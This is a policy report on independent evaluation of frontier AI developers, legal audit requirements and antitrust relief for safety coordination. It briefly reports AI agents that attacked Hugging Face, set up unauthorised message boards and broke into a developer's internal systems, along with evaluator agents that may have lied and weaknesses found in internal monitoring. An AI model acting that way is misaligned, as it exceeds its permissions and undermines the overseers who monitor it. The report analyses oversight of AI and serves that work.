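Safety laws in California and New York rely largely on what developers write about themselves, so the laws' value depends on whether outsiders can check it. In 2026, frontier developers invited a few evaluators in and gave them more access than evaluators had before. Illinois will require outside audits in 2028. Invited evaluators have already seen more than that law guarantees an auditor, but the developers helped choose what they examined and decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

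### What each level of access can reveal

Evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The conclusions they can draw depend on which models they can access and what else they can see. The levels in this table are simplified, and each adds to the ones above it.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | Main gap |
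|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Whether a released model's safeguards fail | Unreleased models and everything inside the company |
| Early access to a model, sometimes with safeguards off | What the model can do before the public gets it | How the company itself uses the model |
| Records of past runs, with the model's written reasoning | What agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it | Runs that the company did not hand over |
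| Internal data and interviews with staff | Whether the company's public statements match its own records | How the behaviour arose in training |
| Training data and the ability to retrain | Which parts of training produced the behaviour | Behaviour in situations nobody has tested |

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, argues that a thorough investigation of an incident needs nearly all of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. Investigators could go further by retraining a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

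The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a more formal scale with four "AI Assurance Levels". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. Its founding framework, which had 47 co-authors, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

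Deeper access can add to what outside evaluators learn. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, which could also see results from unreleased Anthropic models, estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Access doesn't make up for weak methods, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the settings in which the evaluators ran it. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

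### Testing agreements with governments

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025 the American institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. This opened the scheme to smaller developers, who could choose whether to share the results with the governments' institutes.

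President Trump made model sharing more official in June 2026 with an executive order that created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) notes that the order expressly says it may not be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

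The order is an enabling rule. It offers developers an official channel for testing and assures them that accepting the offer won't lead to a licensing system, a prospect that might otherwise have put some of them off. That assurance also weakens the regulatory threat, because an agency can't use the order against a developer that declines. If the Center for American Progress is right that the administration already controls releases informally, developers may be less free to decline than the order suggests.

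These agreements mainly cover models planned for public release, but other models can also be dangerous. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A tester who saw only the models awaiting release might never have seen it. METR had warned in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous before they are publicly deployed.

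Koonin, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that formal safety tests would work well even as a condition of release. He thinks the risks are too broad, a model's uses too flexible and the technology too fast-moving. He is objecting to mandatory tests, but his reasons apply equally to voluntary ones, since a developer's consent doesn't make a test more informative.

### METR's two investigations

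METR's work in 2026 is the best evidence of what an invited evaluator can do. For OpenAI, METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and it also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the OpenAI work. The terms of the Anthropic work come from METR's November assessment, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

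| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, one of them at its request; OpenAI set the dates to cover | At Anthropic's invitation, the pace of its progress and AI's part in it |
| What METR saw | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers | Data on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts, and staff |
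| What the company kept from readers | All but 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, some quantities, and details of how the main model was trained | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Control of publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk and say whether redactions mattered |

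Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out the OpenAI investigation. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. It substantially revised its report after each return visit, so OpenAI's cooperation made the findings much better. But METR could not have compelled OpenAI to allow the second and third visits.

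The investigators still couldn't do everything that METR recommends. OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident, so they could not run it to see whether it would repeat its behavior. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators read only a small part of the evidence themselves and delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR found that these agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that its reading agents had lied.

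The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, the agents' later break-in to its internal systems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to a footnote in the report, however, several researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. An investigator with legal powers would have followed that kind of lead.

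METR relies on good relations with developers, and it disclosed that it knew during the investigation that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and thought legislators should consider compelling access after severe incidents, unless companies volunteered the kind of access that federal crash investigators have.

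At Anthropic, METR had about 11 weeks and access to data that it called unprecedented. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check this estimate properly. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

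Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a road map for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but they justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead.

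Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also reviewed the August risk report and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That criticism appeared on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In October, METR reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after a three-week test, according to its *Updates*.

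Evaluators can therefore publicly criticise the developer that invited them. But this record comes from companies that chose to give evaluators access, so it is weak evidence of how a more secretive developer would treat them.

### Evaluators based inside the company

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed making such access permanent. Anthropic would give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). They would check on the company's conduct and assess models' alignment during training, Amodei wrote in a post reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The rest of his plan, on slowing the industry down, depends on other companies and governments.

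The publication terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI. Evaluators would have direct access to staff and permissions like those of the company's own risk teams, and Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published. It could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). These terms would probably still have allowed Anthropic's redactions in November, since the company said the evidence was sensitive and left METR's conclusions in place.

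Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access", but other developers have been slower to commit. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Elon Musk backed the essay in general terms, and that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction correct but said the details needed work. The six companies that signed the White House accord later that month promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, a much looser commitment that a short annual visit might satisfy.

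OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

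Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less if staff think talking to them is dangerous. California's whistleblower protections do not cover reports made to an outside evaluator, even one who works on site at the developer. Legislators could extend the protections to such reports without setting any rules for the evaluation itself.

### Researchers who test without permission

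Many researchers never receive an invitation, and some developers' terms of service forbid them from looking for safety flaws. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous answers can lose their account or face a lawsuit, even if they meant to report the flaw. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

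People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have some protection. Many companies promise not to take legal action against those who act in good faith, and the Justice Department also protects them. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to expand the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would have protected people who study social media, to give AI safety researchers similar protection. They also proposed government rewards for people who find unsafe behaviour in models. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported a narrower exemption from copyright law, but this would have left researchers exposed under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

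Such a safe harbour would enable researchers and compel developers, who could no longer ban or sue anyone for conduct that met its conditions. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they would not change their practices until the government made them. The companies' lawyers saw risk in offering protection that no law required, so leaving the decision to developers had achieved little.

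Protected testing could help people who want to misuse a model. Klyman and colleagues answer that hostile governments will find the flaws anyway, and that the law would protect only research done under strict rules. Their first point is persuasive for flaws that anyone with an account can find, but less persuasive for a reliable way to extract instructions for a biological weapon. A safe harbour would therefore need to let developers repair flaws of that second kind before researchers publish them.

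A safe harbour is also limited to letting more people test the models that the public can use. It does not give them access to unreleased models, logs or interviews. Independent researchers could find the messages OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki because the wiki was public, but legal protection would not have helped them find the message board inside OpenAI's own network.

### What the law requires or would require

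From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The audit must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

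This audit would examine different things than METR did. The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. The auditor would be less likely to ask whether the test was any good, or how quickly AI was accelerating the company's research. METR also published its account of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, whereas a yearly audit might not cover the attack for many months.

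AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill. Evaluators have begun to work out how audits could give them enough access without exposing either side's secrets. MINT Research describes a testing set-up in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping the prompts secret stops a developer from preparing its model for them and lets a government use sensitive questions about weapons without showing them to the company.

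Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's code of practice requires outside assessment in some circumstances. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

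The code also includes a version of the researchers' safe harbour. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to released models and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. On this point the European terms are stronger than anything METR obtained by invitation, although they cover tests of a model, not a company's internal records.

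The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government much deeper access. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Refusal would cost at least $1 million a day. Developers have asked for milder but still binding federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint includes annual independent audits, and Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

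### What compulsion would gain and lose

Trust is the strongest argument for access by invitation. Developers share confidential information with METR partly because they expect METR to protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An auditor required by law could follow the same rules, but employees might still talk less freely to someone who reports to the Attorney General.

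In California's investigation of OpenAI, subpoenas brought out many incidents that the company had not published, but the state complains that it did not get full records. Legal force seems to be good at extracting facts that a company has already counted. It is harder to demand the kind of help METR's investigators got from engineers, who helped them understand an enormous set of data and fetched more when it proved inadequate.

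The two approaches can work together, as they do in banking, which Amodei used as his comparison. Bank supervisors work closely with a bank's staff, but the bank can't send them away after a critical report. Anthropic's evaluators have only the company's promise to rely on. A law could let a developer choose among qualified evaluators but forbid it to dismiss them over their findings or hide that it had redacted something important.

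Invitations also leave out developers that don't want outside evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 that examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR gave each participant a private report and let it approve which of its non-public evidence was published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. xAI, which also trains frontier models, was not among the participants. The Illinois audit will apply to any developer above its thresholds, including those that would never invite METR. Even a mediocre compulsory audit would reveal more about a company hiding weak safety practices than a voluntary audit that never takes place.

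Evaluators can have conflicts of interest whether they get access by invitation or by law. METR accepts no payment from developers for its assessments and is funded by donations, including about $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026. It does accept free use of developers' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation alone. Many other evaluators are small and depend on fees from the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one later. They cite Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and overlooked its fraud.

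Illinois bans financial conflicts of interest, but the developer will still hire the auditor and presumably pay them. An auditor who wants the same work next year has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this incentive by collecting a levy from developers and assigning the auditors itself. That would also give small evaluators a steady income that didn't depend on pleasing the developers they audit.

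Neither a levy nor a legal right of entry will produce enough qualified evaluators quickly. A few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do much of the serious independent work, and they compete with developers for staff. Illinois wants auditors who are expert and free of conflicts, but many experts have worked for a developer and may own its shares. The European code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could become a common excuse if the field stays this small.

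Deep access also makes an evaluator worth attacking. METR disclosed in August that thieves had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inexperienced firm that entered the market to meet demand from Illinois could hold several developers' secrets with weaker security than the developers themselves have.

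## Would antitrust relief let developers cooperate on safety?

Frontier developers say they want to cooperate on safety but that competition law gets in the way. If they are right, an enabling rule should work unusually well here, because the government would only have to remove a legal risk that its own laws create. The complaint is fairly convincing when developers want to warn one another about threats, but less so when they want to slow down together, because legal permission would do little about their commercial reasons not to.

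### How American law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that independently decides to delay a model does not violate it. If two competitors agree to delay, a court may have to decide whether the agreement is legal.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause looks a lot like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell a product.

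Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company can't count on that.

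Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. Their losses would be $240 million, and the developers would owe $720 million.

The table puts some forms of cooperation in rough order of legal risk. It draws on Felstead and on the legal analysis in Mondaq.

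| What developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model independently | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Warn each other about a specific vulnerability | Low | The information is technical and says little about business plans |
| Agree on a common safety test | Moderate | The test can keep a competitor's product off the market |
| Hire the same auditor, whose findings can pause everyone's work | High | One company's failed test restricts another's output |
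| Agree directly to delay or slow down | Highest | A court may treat it as illegal per se |

Sharing a vulnerability carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning that a certain trick makes a model give out weapons instructions is much the same kind of information. The risk grows if developers also discuss when each will release its repaired model.

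A common test has more effect on competition. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing on how to run the test but deciding separately how to respond to the result.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed plan for developers to delay models together. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would then pause similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions of the plan: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a formal agreement, contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal requirement.

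Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version and a great deal in the formal agreement. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk but would be much less useful.

### The withdrawn guidelines

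Until December 2024, companies could consult general federal guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not deal with AI, but they described "safety zones" for collaborations that the Justice Department and the FTC would not normally challenge. The two agencies withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". He evidently values guidance, though he may oppose an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

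The agencies asked the public in February 2026 what should replace the guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, replied that collaboration in AI can promote competition. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommended reviving a 1996 safe harbour for information sharing, originally written for health care, and extending it to data that companies had combined, anonymised or delayed sharing. These conditions suit market statistics better than information about AI threats, since a warning about an attack needs to be specific and immediate.

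Another submission proposed protecting joint research by companies with less than 25% of the market. If that limit applied to the partners' combined share, any two of five equally large frontier developers would exceed it.

The comment period closed in May, and by July the agencies had not issued a replacement. In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering guidance on AI safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, who were still asking for such guidance.

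### Amodei's proposal and the waiver

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without stopping training altogether. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

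His plan has three steps. First, each company would host evaluators, which would let developers verify one another's promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it. He also wants to keep advanced chips away from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

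The antitrust problems come from the second step. Holland & Knight explain that it could consist of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software with a certain success rate, the developer would need safety certifications before continuing. Developers could also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint affects a company only once its model becomes dangerous enough, whereas a cap on computing power restricts everyone from the start and looks much more like a production quota.

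Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Permission to talk is much narrower than permission to make agreements. But in a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, he also mentions waivers as a way to allow coordination itself, so it is unclear how broad a waiver he wants.

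Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. He later said the company didn't need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work on giving the public confidence in its safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. None of the three agreed to a particular limit.

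Musk supported something quite different from what Amodei had asked for. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Delaying releases would not address two of Amodei's main worries. One is that AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

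The two most important governments, those of the US and China, also rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins". The newspaper *China Daily* complained that Amodei was proposing a club and had written its rules before saying who could join. In his November follow-up, Amodei welcomed a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement on the pace of development.

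### A lawsuit within six days

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that almost all of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

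The case has obvious weaknesses. Agreeing publicly with an essay is different from agreeing to delay a product, and the subscribers would have to show that a slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. Still, the case gives company lawyers good reason to be careful. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if safety depends on private agreements between profit-making companies.

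### How much the law holds developers back

Some of the best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' safety association, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

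The developers clearly want to stop competitors from copying their models, so indifference is unlikely to explain their silence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, adds that a busy researcher may give up on contacting another company if a lawyer has to review the idea first. It cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal departments would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival developers.

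This evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in relief. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit, and the article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for an exemption. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Developers have been asking for clearer rules since well before the pacing debate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request by Anthropic for guidance on what the industry could do together. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that promise would probably require the kind of agreement that worries antitrust lawyers.

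But the legal risk has not stopped developers from working together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held their talks in 2026 without a waiver. Anthropic also runs Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members share sensitive technical information and use the company's Mythos model to find security flaws. According to AI Central, an analysis in the publication ProMarket argued in April that the consortium could itself violate the Sherman Act. Developers seem willing to accept some antitrust risk when a project is valuable enough to them.

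Granting relief would be one way to find out how much antitrust law discourages developers from cooperating on safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports an exemption, argued in a press release from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still shared little, legislators would know that something else was stopping them.

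### The case against an exemption

In his remark about "moat-digging", Ferguson warned that large developers could use safety standards to keep out new competitors. If Congress both regulated the industry and let its leading companies cooperate, those companies could help design requirements that only they could afford, and an excluded company would find it harder to sue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and adds that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead.

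Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, says the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Woodward has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, says existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products and AI is not exempt from them.

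These officials are persuasive about most safety work, because a company can repair its own model without consulting competitors and can probably warn them about the flaw. But none of them has promised that a coordinated slowdown would be legal, and Mondaq notes that conversations about release dates or the pace of development are much closer to the limits of the law. Kanter also says companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, but in the delay-or-rush game, a developer that waits alone loses business to a rival that doesn't wait.

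Even if every federal official approved, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The September lawsuit shows that this worry is realistic. An exemption would protect developers better than any official's assurance, but it would also protect them if they misused it.

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but favoured guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, since officials might then excuse other anticompetitive agreements for whatever social goals were popular at the time. That objection applies less to a law limited to named AI dangers, because Congress itself would have weighed safety against competition.

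### Four forms of relief

The main proposals differ in whom they would protect developers from and how quickly they could help.

| Form of relief | Protection | Speed | Agreements to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Against federal agencies and private plaintiffs, if developers meet its conditions | Slow to pass, quick to use afterwards | Can cover them |
| Agency guidance | Against federal enforcement in practice; courts may find it persuasive | Fairly quick | Can explain how the agencies would judge them |
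| Review letter | Against the agency that wrote it, for one described plan | Often months for each request | Only if the agency is satisfied |
| Government-run talks | None by themselves | Potentially quick | No protection |

The leading exemption bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Schiff and Banks introduced on 23 July 2026 alongside a matching House bill. It would protect information sharing and, in its second part, agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. The cooperation must address a listed danger, such as AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction, escapes human oversight, or improves itself in a way that could lead to one of the other dangers.

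Before delaying anything together, companies would have to tell the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and what they would restrict, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if they couldn't prove they qualified or if their plan was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. This condition should discourage abuse, but it could also disqualify honest developers. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves commercial advantage and America's lead over China, and a plaintiff could argue that these are substantial purposes too. The exemption is a defence that a company raises after being sued, so the company might still spend years in court before it could rely on the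 exemption.

The bill has two other weaknesses that legislators could easily fix. It states that its information-sharing part does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it includes no such statement for agreements to delay. It also keeps companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back their products. The department could publish each notice after removing dangerous technical details.

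Agency guidance would be easier to produce and revise. Felstead recommends that it explain when a pause might qualify for the rule of reason. But an administration can withdraw guidance as easily as it issues it, as happened in December 2024. Guidance also can't stop a private lawsuit. After the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, some companies were still uncertain enough that Congress passed the 2015 law on sharing threat information.

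A review letter suits a plan that developers can describe in detail, such as contracts with a shared auditor. The Justice Department reviews the proposal and tells them whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. These procedures are too slow for responding to an attack already under way, and a letter about one plan gives little assurance to companies with a different one.

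Government-run talks come closest to the mediation Amodei wanted. An official in the room could keep the conversation away from prices and release dates. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to meet regularly to develop standards. But an official's encouragement doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity merely because government employees might have known about their scheme and tacitly approved it.

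For warnings about threats, the best choice is probably guidance now and the information-sharing part of the exemption later, since such warnings have clear benefits and rarely reduce competition. Agreements to slow down deserve stricter conditions, because a useful one would deliberately restrict what companies develop or sell.

### What permission would change

Antitrust relief would help most where developers gain from cooperating. A company that learns how a rival detected a distillation attack can protect its own model the same day, and it loses little by sharing similar information in return.

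Antitrust relief could also help developers that want to give the government more time to test their models. In 2026 the White House asked for a voluntary 30-day review, after reportedly considering 90 days. Just Security points out that a company that offered 90 days on its own would give its competitors a two-month advantage. An agreement could give them all the same delay, but it would fail if an important competitor refused to join.

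A pacing agreement has the same problem, more severely. An exemption would let developers sign an agreement that sets damages for cheating, and would remove an important reason for a court to refuse to enforce it. But the bill creates no penalty for breaking an agreement and no organisation to detect cheating. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must also specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The developers would have to settle all of that among themselves.

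The developers that signed would have even less power over one that refused to. If they punished it, perhaps by jointly refusing to deal with it, they would probably fall outside the exemption and might be guilty of an illegal boycott.

Amodei recognises this limit. In his September essay, as quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all US frontier developers the "most effective method of pacing" because it also covers unwilling companies. In his November follow-up, he proposes federal legislation that would include limits on how quickly AI can improve itself.

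A legal duty would also remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead explains that if Congress required developers to stop at specified danger levels, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring with each other. A rule compelling a slowdown would give developers the legal protection they want from an exemption, and it would bind those that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, which is the main reason to permit voluntary agreements in the meantime.

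## Can rewards draw developers into stricter safety practice?

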